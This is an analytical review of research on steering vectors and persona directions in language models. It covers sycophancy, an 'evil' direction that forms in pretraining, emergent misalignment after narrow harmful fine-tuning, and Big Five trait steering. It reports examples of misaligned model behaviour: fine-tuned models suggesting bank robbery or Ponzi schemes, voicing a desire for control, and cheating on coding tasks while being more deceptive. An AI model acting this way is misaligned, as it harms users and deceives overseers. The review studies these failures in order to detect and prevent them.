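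A role's name did not reliably predict its effect on sycophancy. In Gemma, steering towards the conformist roles barely changed sycophancy. In Qwen, which had less room to become more sycophantic, the Pacifist vector made the model repeat itself. Steering towards two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen only steering away from them did.

A sceptical model might also reject true claims. The researchers checked this in Qwen with eight true and eight false claims. The model gave the correct fact all 16 times under each of the Skeptic, Judge and targeted vectors, and also without steering. Under Devil's Advocate it did so 13 times, and the other three answers were unclear. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Only the eight true claims test whether the model still agrees when it should, and a model that wrongly rejected 30% of true claims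 would still have about a 6% chance of passing all eight. The grader was another language model that was not blinded to which vector had produced each answer, and most of the saved answers were cut off at 500 characters.

The role vectors all had cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.17 with the targeted vector. The targeted vector points towards sycophancy, so a role vector that worked by reversing it should have a negative similarity. The critical roles had negative similarities in Qwen but zero or positive ones in Gemma, so their effect in Gemma can't come from moving the model backwards along the targeted vector.

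### Several routes to one behaviour

Two quite different vectors could have the same effect because they differ only in ways that the rest of the model ignores. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes this argument with a linear approximation. If $J$ is the matrix that turns a small change in the activation into a change in the output, adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ changes the output by about $\alpha J\mathbf{v}$. Any vector $\mathbf{v}_0$ with $J\mathbf{v}_0=0$ has no effect, so

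$$J(\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{v}_0)=J\mathbf{v}$$

For example, if the output depended only on the first of two coordinates, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) would steer identically, although their cosine similarity is 0.20.

The paper's experiments support this less well than the algebra does. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods produced agreeableness vectors with a similarity of −0.33, and the steered texts scored almost the same for agreeableness. But the scores would also match if neither vector had any effect. For sentiment, the similarity was −0.54 and the results again barely differed, which is hard to explain if both vectors were steering effectively.

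The vectors might also act on different causes of the same behaviour. A targeted vector could reduce the influence of the user's opinion, while the Skeptic vector could bring out a character who disagrees for its own reasons. Or the two vectors could have different initial effects that produce the same change a few layers later. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that a low cosine similarity can't distinguish between these possibilities. One could test whether activations in later layers shift in the same way under each vector.

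Successfully steering a model with a vector does not show that the model uses that direction when it is sycophantic on its own. Ablation would be a better test. A developer who only wants to reduce sycophancy can use any vector that works. For monitoring, however, it matters which directions the model itself uses, because a probe along one direction could miss sycophancy that arises in another way.

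### Sycophancy and agreeableness

Agreeable people avoid conflict, so agreeableness is the obvious Big Five trait to compare with sycophancy. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested the link using only prompts. The study had 13 open models play 275 personas, from an asset-stripping financier to a monk, and respond to 4,950 opinions that ended with a request for agreement. Each model also completed a 40-item agreeableness questionnaire as each persona.

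In nine models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B. Of the other four, Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, and Gemma 3 1B, Yi 6B and GPT-OSS 20B had negative correlations, down to −0.48. (The abstract reports a largest effect size of 2.33, but the largest in the results is 1.28.)

In all nine models with a positive correlation, the average persona was less sycophantic than the default assistant. On a sycophancy scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 with no persona, 0.09 with the more agreeable half of the personas and 0.01 with the less agreeable half. Agreeableness therefore can't be the main reason for the default assistant's sycophancy. Agreement with an opinion is also an imperfect measure of sycophancy, since personas such as a financier and a monk may hold different views.

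Evidence from activations is limited. In preliminary results from small models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) found that the sycophancy vector was closest to extraversion. The three motives for sycophancy that Jain and colleagues gave Gemma-2 also mix traits. The passive version combines gentleness and flexibility, both parts of agreeableness, with dependence on others and a lack of prudence. The strategic version combines flexibility with insincerity and liveliness, a part of extraversion.

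People's impressions of sycophancy in chatbots divide in a similar way. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of sycophancy correlated at 0.47 with perceived agreeableness and 0.27 with extraversion. Of the components of sycophancy, uncritical agreement correlated most strongly with agreeableness, at 0.48, while obsequiousness correlated at only 0.29. People trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more.

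## Where does the evil direction come from in training?

The evil direction seems to form during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of text. Researchers could extract the direction within the first 0.22% of pretraining in the model they have followed most closely. Later fine-tuning on a few thousand pieces of bad advice can make a model malicious on unrelated topics, and this seems to draw on directions the model already had. Researchers disagree about whether such fine-tuning brings out a villainous character or strengthens a general tendency to cause harm.

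### The first traces in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied OLMo-3-7B because its developers had published checkpoints, copies of the model saved during pretraining. They chose 17, mostly from early in the run. At each checkpoint, they used the descriptions of Alex to try to extract directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour, then steered that checkpoint with the resulting directions.

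Extraction first worked about 0.22% of the way through a pretraining run of more than 5 trillion tokens. The evil direction reached its full steering effect at roughly the same point, by about 12 billion tokens.

The true onset could be earlier. The method needs coherent answers that show the trait, and the first checkpoints couldn't write them. A model might represent malice before it can write a malicious sentence, so 0.22% is the latest date at which the directions formed. (The paper calls it a lower bound, but its own reasoning makes it an upper one.)

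The share of answers that passed the filter generally rose during pretraining, but the steering effect didn't rise with it. Some directions from checkpoints with few usable answers steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints.

Humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest that evil is shallow and common online, while humour takes skills that the model was still acquiring. Results from a second model, Apertus-8B, complicate this explanation. Apertus also was rarely funny on request until its last checkpoints, yet steering made it more humorous than OLMo-3. The researchers used one layer and one strength per trait at every checkpoint, and a poor choice for humour may partly explain why it seemed to develop slowly.

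The earliest directions could steer the finished model even though their cosine similarity with the final directions was only about 0.3. Geometry helps explain this. A push of length 1 along an early direction moves the activation about 0.3 along the final direction and 0.95 at right angles to it. If the movement at right angles has little effect, the early direction should act like a smaller push along the final one. The results fit this explanation, since directions from later checkpoints had a larger effect on the finished model. The directions changed most in early pretraining and then settled. The kind of evil also changed, with sadism becoming more common in the answers used for extraction.

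The Apertus results support only part of this account. The first available checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, which is too late to test the 0.22% figure. All four traits developed broadly as they did in OLMo-3, but evil directions extracted before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens barely steered the finished chat model. The evidence that a very early evil direction still steers the finished model therefore comes only from OLMo-3.

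### What post-training changes

OLMo-3 became a chat model in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trained it on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that a program could check.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the pretraining directions to the model after each stage of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the impolite direction had less effect and the other three had more. The evil and sycophantic directions lost much of their effect after DPO, and reinforcement learning changed little.

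The rise in evil after supervised fine-tuning is hard to interpret. The paper suggests that directions are easier to extract from models that follow instructions, but every direction in this test came from the base model. A change of format may explain the rise better, because the base model continued stories about Alex while the later versions answered as chat assistants. The drop at DPO is easier to interpret because the format was the same before and after.

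DPO made the model respond less to the same steering, but it didn't erase the direction, so further training might make the model act on it again.

### Narrow training, broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and discovered emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful fine-tuning. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

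Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that models can become broadly misaligned without training on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any area made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. One model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

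The effect doesn't depend on safety training. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

Reinforcement learning also produced it when the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. Rewards give the model much less information than example answers do, because each attempt receives only a number. The researchers took the result as a hint that training draws on something the model already represents. Some of these models also referred to other characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy persona" and AntiGPT.

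### The toxic persona feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues compared its SAE features before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on middle-layer activations from some of the model's pretraining text. Then they ran 44 test prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They steered with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

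Feature 10, named for its place in that ranking, had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

They called it the "toxic persona" feature for three reasons. In pretraining text, it is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it is strongly active on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. When they steered the model with it, the model answered like a comically evil character. The increase in its activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

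The other nine features suggest that a single villainous persona is too simple an explanation. Six relate to sarcasm or something similar, such as satirical bad advice, and the other three relate to fiction or first-person narrative. The features also differed in the misbehaviour they produced. Feature 10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, while a satire feature caused factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models had the same pattern of misbehaviour as any single feature.

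Feature 10 could serve as an early warning. It rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored zero for misalignment, but it was more deceptive.

Misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which only one answer still counted as misaligned, and that answer was ambiguous. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment, but that model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good advice from another field therefore seems to suppress broad misalignment more than it suppresses the habit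 of writing insecure code.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the features whose activation fell during fine-tuning. Restoring some of them realigned the misaligned models, but suppressing them in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. These features seem to protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona feature drives it.

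### Villains in the web pages

GPT-4o is a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat this work on it. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) partly replicated the work in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where features for villains and gaslighting became more active. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to four open models and tried to trace the features to the kind of text they came from.

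Fine-tuning each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of its answers to eight open-ended questions misaligned. Each model was compared with a copy trained on good advice from the same field, so that changes due to the topic would cancel out. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

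About a fifth of the features they selected for steering could cause misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, is active on attempts to put a model into an "evil" or uncensored mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% for fine-tuning. The best feature in Qwen reached only 16%, less than any of Qwen's three fine-tunes. Features picked at random from those that had risen most almost never caused coherent misalignment, so a large rise alone doesn't make a feature important.

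To see what text activates these features, the researchers searched a sample of a million web documents from an open pretraining collection, because the four models' own training data isn't public. The documents that activated the features most strongly included stories about dark and manipulative characters, accounts of coercion and domination, and sarcastic commentary. Many were opinion posts or descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites.

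This search finds text that a feature responds to, which may differ from the text that created the feature. OLMo-3 would suit a stricter test, because the collection comes from the same project and the model's checkpoints are public. Researchers could remove the kind of text the search finds early in pretraining and check whether an evil direction still formed.

Vetter and colleagues tested whether training a finished model on the documents could make it misaligned. They turned the documents into training examples in two ways. In the first, a language model wrote a suitable user question for each document, and the cleaned-up document served as the answer. In the second, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

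Training on the human-written answers never produced more than 4.6% misalignment, and in that case 32% of the model's responses were incoherent. The synthetic answers raised misalignment to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with fewer than 10% of responses incoherent. Synthetic answers inspired by random documents reached only 4.0% under the same settings, so the villainous content mattered as well as the form. The human-written and synthetic versions both paired a question with an answer, so the difference between them probably lies in how the answers were written, since a fan page about a villain doesn't read like an assistant's reply even when the question fits it.

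The researchers tentatively suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona learned in pretraining to the assistant's role. Examples written in an assistant's voice would do this efficiently, whereas a web page about a villain describes someone other than the assistant.

### Do misaligned models share a direction?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested other researchers' proposal that every harmful dataset activates the same evil direction. If so, a developer could protect against all of these datasets by monitoring or removing that one direction. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models on different datasets and extracted a misalignment direction from each. Some datasets contained the same material in two formats. For example, bad medical advice also appeared as computer code.

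| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
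| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Datasets in a conversational format gave similar directions, but datasets written as code often did not. Changing the format also made training produce 52.5% less misalignment on average.

Nadaf found that fine-tuning had shifted the activations of three versions of Qwen2.5-14B in nearly the same direction, with a similarity index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random modifications of the model. But all three were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, so this agrees with Li and colleagues' results.

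Li and colleagues also removed directions from the OLMo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. They take this as evidence against a universal direction, which it is. But if the model's answers normally lie on the benign side of the insecure-code direction, removing it would itself push them towards misalignment, which may account for part of the increase.

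Misaligned models might use the same components even if their directions differ. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for attention heads that matter in several fine-tuned models and found three shared locations. At these locations, activations copied from one model could partly replace another's, at least on fixed answers.

### Blocking the direction during training

The studies above found directions linked to emergent misalignment by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead extracted directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations came from the prompt's description of the speaker. He did this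 in four fields, including medicine and code, and kept a four-dimensional subspace for each. The subspaces overlapped hundreds of times more than random ones would.

He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared directions from its activations at every step. The removal reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

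This helps address the concern that an evil direction extracted from system prompts might represent only the wording of those prompts. The bad advice came without any prompt about a reckless speaker, yet blocking the directions stopped the misalignment. The directions must therefore represent something that the model also uses without a prompt describing a villain.

The blocked model in Nadaf's experiment didn't learn to give bad advice in the original field either. The intervention may have prevented it from learning any kind of bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show that broad misalignment depends on a separate structure. Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Either the model has other ways to express misalignment once it has formed, or the later intervention is too weak. All of these results come from a single model.

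### A selected character or a stronger tendency to harm?

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the insecure code used in fine-tuning is evidence about the character writing it. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably not a helpful assistant, so the model shifts towards a character who would do this and who also behaves badly in other ways.

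Alternatively, the model may keep the Assistant persona while training strengthens a general harmfulness feature. This feature would make the bad code more likely, which lowers the training loss, and would also make harmful answers more likely in other contexts.

A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post objected that the persona selection model could explain almost any result. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless and well-meaning, so the theory would also have explained a harmless but sloppy model if fine-tuning had produced one. A co-author replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, since the vulnerabilities appear for no apparent reason. He also pointed to a model that learned outdated bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

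The commenter is right that careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones, but a large dataset can outweigh that. Suppose there are 1,000 careless programmers for each malicious one, and each example is just 1% more likely to come from the malicious one. If the model treats 1,000 examples as independent work by a single author, the odds of malice become

$$\frac{1}{1000}\times 1.01^{1000}\approx 21$$

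or 21 to 1. If each example were 1% more likely to come from a careless programmer, the same calculation would make malice even less plausible than before. The prediction therefore depends on which kind of author the examples fit better, and researchers could estimate that before they train the model. Fine-tuning only loosely resembles this calculation, but a forecast made in advance would answer the objection better than any explanation after the fact.

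Several of the best-known results fit both readings. The direction exists before fine-tuning, steering works both ways, and a little benign data reverses the damage. The security-course experiment is less decisive than it looks. It kept the code the same and changed only the apparent intent, but inserting a vulnerability without warning is also more harmful than showing one to a student who asked for it, so a harmfulness feature could also respond to the difference. The result may not hold in smaller models. In Nadaf's experiments with Qwen, models trained on the course material gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than models trained on the plain insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%).

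The variety of misbehaviour is stronger evidence, and it counts against a single general feature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Wang and colleagues saw the same in GPT-4o. Models trained on code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. A single harmfulness feature should produce much the same mixture each time. Several characters could explain the variety, but so could several narrower features for different kinds of harm.

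The decline of the assistant-identity features is more specific evidence for the character reading. If training only added harmfulness, the model would have no obvious reason to represent itself less as an assistant. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature for claims to be an assistant in the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. Their failed attempt to use human-written text also supports this reading. Training on the documents usually made the villain features more active but didn't produce coherent misalignment, so greater activity was not enough by itself. The increase may have been too small, though, since strong steering with the same kind of feature does produce it.

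Li and colleagues provide the best evidence against a complete change of character, which should make the model evil on every topic. They measured the distance between 822 real user prompts and the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

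To check this, Li and colleagues told four original models to be evil and repeated the measurement on a broader set of prompts. The average correlation was only −0.08, which they take to show that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting a persona. But the correlation varied widely between models. It was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in OLMo, where the fine-tuned model had almost the same value (−0.65). In OLMo, at least, this test can't distinguish a model prompted to be evil from the fine-tuned model.

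A weaker version of persona selection fits these results better than either extreme. Fine-tuning seems to make several villainous or sarcastic characters more likely and the Assistant less likely, with the largest shift on prompts that resemble the training data. This is still an inference, and it may have the same flexibility that the commenter complained about. Measuring traits unrelated to harm would test it better, because a change of character should alter them too, while a harmfulness feature should mostly not affect them. Wang and colleagues found one such change in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which gave more satirical and absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice and had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction.

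## Can Big Five traits be found and steered in the same way?

Researchers have found directions for all the Big Five traits, and these directions can predict a trait well. Steering with them is less reliable. It can change which statements a model picks on a questionnaire, but its effect on free text ranges from barely visible to large, depending on the method, trait and model.

### Fictional characters as a scale

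The method for finding an evil direction compares answers that show the trait with answers that don't. Big Five traits vary by degree, so Frising and Balcells scored fictional characters on each trait. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 characters, including Hamlet and Hermione Granger, and briefly explain each rating. The ratings gave each character five scores, and the explanations served as a description of the character.

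The researchers then put each description in the system prompt, told the model to respond consistently with it, and asked ten questions. Personality should matter for some of these, such as one about a difficult decision, and hardly at all for others, such as "What are the primary colors?" At every layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait and fitted a linear regression:

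$$s=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}+b$$

Here $s$ is a score, $\mathbf{a}$ is the average activation of the characters with that score, and $b$ is a constant. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ are the trait's direction at that layer.

Ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow at most 41 different totals, so each question supplies at most 41 data points, while an activation in this model holds 8,192 numbers. A regression with that many weights can fit 41 scores perfectly even if they are random, so a close fit would prove very little. The directions therefore need a test on new material, and Frising and Balcells used adjectives with a known link to the high or low end of each trait. The directions separated the two ends cleanly for all five traits, most cleanly in the middle to late layers.

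A more serious weakness is that the model supplied both the activations and the scores. The scores fell within the range of 300,000 human respondents, which makes them plausible for people in general but not necessarily right for these characters. For example, when answering as Tony Soprano, the mob boss, Llama disagreed that he feels little concern for others, because he is loyal to his family and friends. Answering as Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*, it strongly agreed. A viewer might rate Tony quite differently. The directions therefore capture Llama's predictions of how characters would describe themselves. The characters came from an online personality test with its own baseline data, so it should be possible to refit the directions with scores from outside the model.

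### Questionnaires, prompts and free text

To test steering, Frising and Balcells gave the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five typical of introverts, and asked it to pick the five that fit it best. They added the extraversion direction at the last token of the prompt, in all layers. As they raised the strength, the model's choices shifted in steps from the introverted statements to the extraverted ones. The most reliable direction came from activations averaged over the prompt. Beyond a strength of 0.4, positive or negative, the answers became gibberish.

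This test is easy to pass because half of its ten statements came from the questionnaire that supplied the scores, and because a model can pick "I am the life of the party" without giving livelier responses elsewhere.

Steering also had no effect when the prompt described a personality. With a description of an extraverted character in the system prompt, the model chose extraverted statements at every steering strength, including strengths that had made it choose introverted ones before. Like an evil direction, the extraversion direction may partly record the prompt's wording. Steering changes that record at one token, but the description can still influence every word of the answer.

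Steering barely changed the model's free-text answers. This result is limited evidence, because the researchers judged the answers by reading them and some of the questions gave the model no opportunity to express personality. The researchers also suggest that a setting such as customer support might override the steering, as the character description did.

The weak effect on free text could also be due to how briefly they steered, and not to any difference between the Big Five and evil. They steered only the last token of the prompt, whereas Izawa and colleagues steered every token of the answer. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) also adds its Big Five directions at every generated token, so the shift lasts for the whole response.

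Frising and Balcells also saw no systematic difference when they varied the layer at which they added the direction. This is weak evidence that the layer doesn't matter, because they report the result in one sentence of the main text, without numbers, and their main experiments steered all layers at once.

They conclude that fine-tuning is more reliable for now. *Persona cartography charting language model personality* gives some support for this. It trains small sets of extra weights for the Big Five in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and reports that simple arithmetic on those weights can strengthen, reverse or combine traits.

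### Three interventions in small Llama models

Two ICML 2026 workshop abstracts compare three ways of using a Big Five direction in small Llama models: adding the difference in means, steering with a probe's direction, and directional ablation.

According to the earlier abstract, *The Steerable Self*, adding the difference in means had the most consistent effect, towards both the high and low ends of a trait. At the best layer, it raised the judge's average score by about 25%. Probe steering and ablation had the same peak layers but didn't reliably change behaviour. The abstract places the useful direction in the early to middle layers.

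In the later abstract, for *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta rates probe steering and ablation slightly more favorably, crediting them with partial control at best. Sheta also emphasizes differences between traits more. Agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably, while neuroticism resisted steering in both directions. This is hard to reconcile with the same abstract's claim that adding the direction works reliably for all five traits. Neither abstract gives scores for individual traits, names the best layers or mentions a control with random directions, so we can't tell how strongly neuroticism resisted.

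### Why a direction can predict a trait and fail to change it

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, provide the clearest examples of prediction without control. They looked for single SAE features that steer Big Five traits in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with 32 layers. For each trait they used 500 pairs of sentences, and both sentences in a pair begin with the same situation. For example, a boss needs a project by the end of the day, and the speaker organises the work and meets the deadline in one sentence but procrastinates in the other.

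A feature became a candidate if it was active in many more sentences of one kind than of the other. The researchers then steered with the candidates and checked whether the model's answers to open questions changed as expected. Three psychologists reviewed 723 candidates and accepted 138 of them, or 19%. A language model judge accepted 286, but the psychologists had accepted only 103 of those, or 36%. This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on a language model alone to decide whether steering worked.

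One feature that failed at steering, in layer 23, was active in 88.4% of the conscientious sentences and 9.6% of the careless ones. But when the researchers asked the model how it would behave in a complex situation, its answer was to remain calm and focused, whether they steered strongly towards the feature or strongly away from it. The openness feature they chose for steering, in layer 6, was a much weaker predictor. In a reworded version of the data, it was active in 208 of the 500 sentences that showed openness and 113 of the 500 that didn't.

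The layer 23 feature may only detect conscientiousness in the input, without affecting the model's output. It is also in a late layer, where steering tends to be weak.

A probe can also fail for a more mathematical reason. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, $t+n$ and $n$, where $t$ is the level of the trait and $n$ depends on the topic of the question. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to recover $t$ exactly, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. The difference in means has direction $(1,0)$, because $n$ has the same average in both groups when they answer the same questions.

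Now suppose that later layers use the sum of the two numbers. The effect of adding each direction is

$$(1,0)\cdot(1,1)=1$$

$$(1,-1)\cdot(1,1)=0$$

Pushing along the difference in means raises the sum, but pushing along the perfect probe's direction leaves it unchanged. The probe uses the second number only to remove noise, and pushing on that number cancels the effect of pushing on the first. Regression directions like those of Frising and Balcells may fail to steer for the same reason.

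This could explain why probe steering failed in the small Llama models at layers where adding the difference in means worked. But Sheta describes the interventions as sharing one geometric direction. If the two directions were almost identical, which their cosine similarity would show, something else would have to explain the failure, perhaps the strength of the steering.

### Why a failed ablation proves little

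Reversing a direction reverses the effect of steering, but it makes no difference to ablation. The part that ablation removes is the same either way:

$$(\hat{\mathbf{v}}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}=\big((-\hat{\mathbf{v}})\cdot\mathbf{h}\big)(-\hat{\mathbf{v}})$$

Ablating a direction has the same effect whether it runs from introversion to extraversion or the reverse. Reversing the direction therefore can't switch ablation from raising the trait to lowering it, so ablation is bound to look worse than steering when researchers test whether a method can do both.

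Ablation also does little if the projection starts close to zero, which may be true of an ordinary assistant. Suppose extraverted answers have an average projection of 3, introverted answers −2, and the default assistant's answers 0.3. Ablation changes the assistant's projection by only 0.3, while steering can easily change it by 2. If the assistant's answers stay the same after ablation, that may be because there was almost nothing to remove.

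A fairer test would start from a model that clearly shows the trait. Ablation should make a model less extraverted if it was prompted to be extraverted, and more outgoing if it was prompted to be introverted. It's unclear from the two abstracts whether the models had such prompts. Even if ablation failed this test, the model might also represent extraversion along other directions, as it may do with evil.

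### A layer for each trait and prompt

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) choose a layer for each trait and adjust the choice to each prompt, whereas many studies steer at one fixed layer. They compute each layer's direction as the difference in mean last-token activations between texts labelled high and low on a trait. They then combine the directions from different layers into one per trait, giving more weight to layers that separate the two groups well.

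To find a trait's standard layer, they add a tiny amount of its direction at one layer at a time, while the model reads short neutral prompts. Then they score each layer by how much the model's prediction of the next token changes:

$$S=\lambda_1\lVert\mathbf{p}_1-\mathbf{p}_0\rVert+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p}_0,\mathbf{p}_1)+\lambda_3\,\phi$$

The vectors $\mathbf{p}_0$ and $\mathbf{p}_1$ hold the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after steering. The first term is the distance between them. The second is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart they are, which gives more weight to likely tokens. The last, $\phi$, is the share of prompts for which the most likely token changes. The three weights $\lambda$ are the same for every trait, and the layer with the highest $S$ becomes the standard layer.

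For each new prompt, the researchers also find the layer where steering changes the token scores most. They then put 80% of the steering weight on the standard layer and 20% on this one.

GPT-based judges rated how strongly the answers showed each trait, from 1 to 5. The table gives the gap between steering up and steering down in Llama-3-8B:

| Trait | Both layers | Standard layer only | Prompt's layer only |
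|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.8 | 1.34 | 1.5 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Agreeableness | 3.2 | 1.72 | 1.7 |
| Neuroticism | 3.0 | 1.75 | 0.2 |
| Average | 2.64 | 1.47 | 0.98 |

Gemma-3-4B gave the same ranking, with averages of 2.8, 2.06 and 1.6. (The paper prints 1.8 for the last one, but its five values average 1.6.)

The layer with a fifth of the weight adds a surprising amount. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a small push at a sensitive layer affects the first words of an answer, and that the effect grows as the model continues from them. Alternatively, steering at any two layers may work better than steering at one. Comparing the result with that of a randomly chosen second layer would distinguish between these explanations.

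The selection method also can't show where a trait arises, because the score $S$ counts any change in the next token, including changes unrelated to the trait. A layer where almost any small perturbation changes the model's output would score high for all five traits.

The gaps in the table don't show how far each trait moved from its starting point. Before steering, Llama-3-8B scored 4.2 for agreeableness and 1.6 for neuroticism. Steering lowered agreeableness to 1.3 but raised it only to 4.5. It raised neuroticism to 4.0 and lowered it to 1.0, the bottom of the scale. An assistant that is already kind and calm has little room to become kinder or calmer, so part of the resistance that Sheta found in neuroticism could be a floor effect. A floor effect can't explain why her models also resisted becoming more neurotic. The models in Bhandari and colleagues' study varied, though, and Ministral-8B's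 neuroticism rose only from 1.0 to 2.0.

Fluency held up in most conditions, but the score for Llama-3-8B's neurotic answers fell from 4.3 to 3.4 out of 5. The fluency judge's instructions, as printed, are to rate the trait, but this is probably a printing error because the fluency scores don't follow the trait scores. General knowledge was also fairly stable. Llama-3-8B's MMLU scores changed by between −2.2 and +0.5 percentage points, though its score on a separate reasoning test fell by as much as 6 points.

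These effects are large compared with the barely visible changes that Frising and Balcells saw in free text. The sample answers match the scores. When asked how it would approach an essay, the model steered towards low conscientiousness writes that it might copy something from the internet, then that it will play video games. It also writes that it will probably fail and that its brain hurts, which sounds anxious as well as careless.

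Zhang and colleagues had less success with differences in means. They compared Panickssery and colleagues' difference-in-means method with their own SAE features on a personality questionnaire for language models. The SAE features could usually raise or lower a trait. The differences in means could raise or lower agreeableness and openness, but could move extraversion and conscientiousness in only one direction. When steered with differences in means, the model also failed to give a valid answer to about 20% of the questions on those two traits, and it gave almost no usable answers on neuroticism.

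This seems to contradict *The Steerable Self*, where difference in means was the best method. Steering strength is a likely reason. Zhang and colleagues tuned the strength for their SAE features, but took the strength for difference in means from earlier work on other models. If a model can't complete a questionnaire, the steering was probably too strong.

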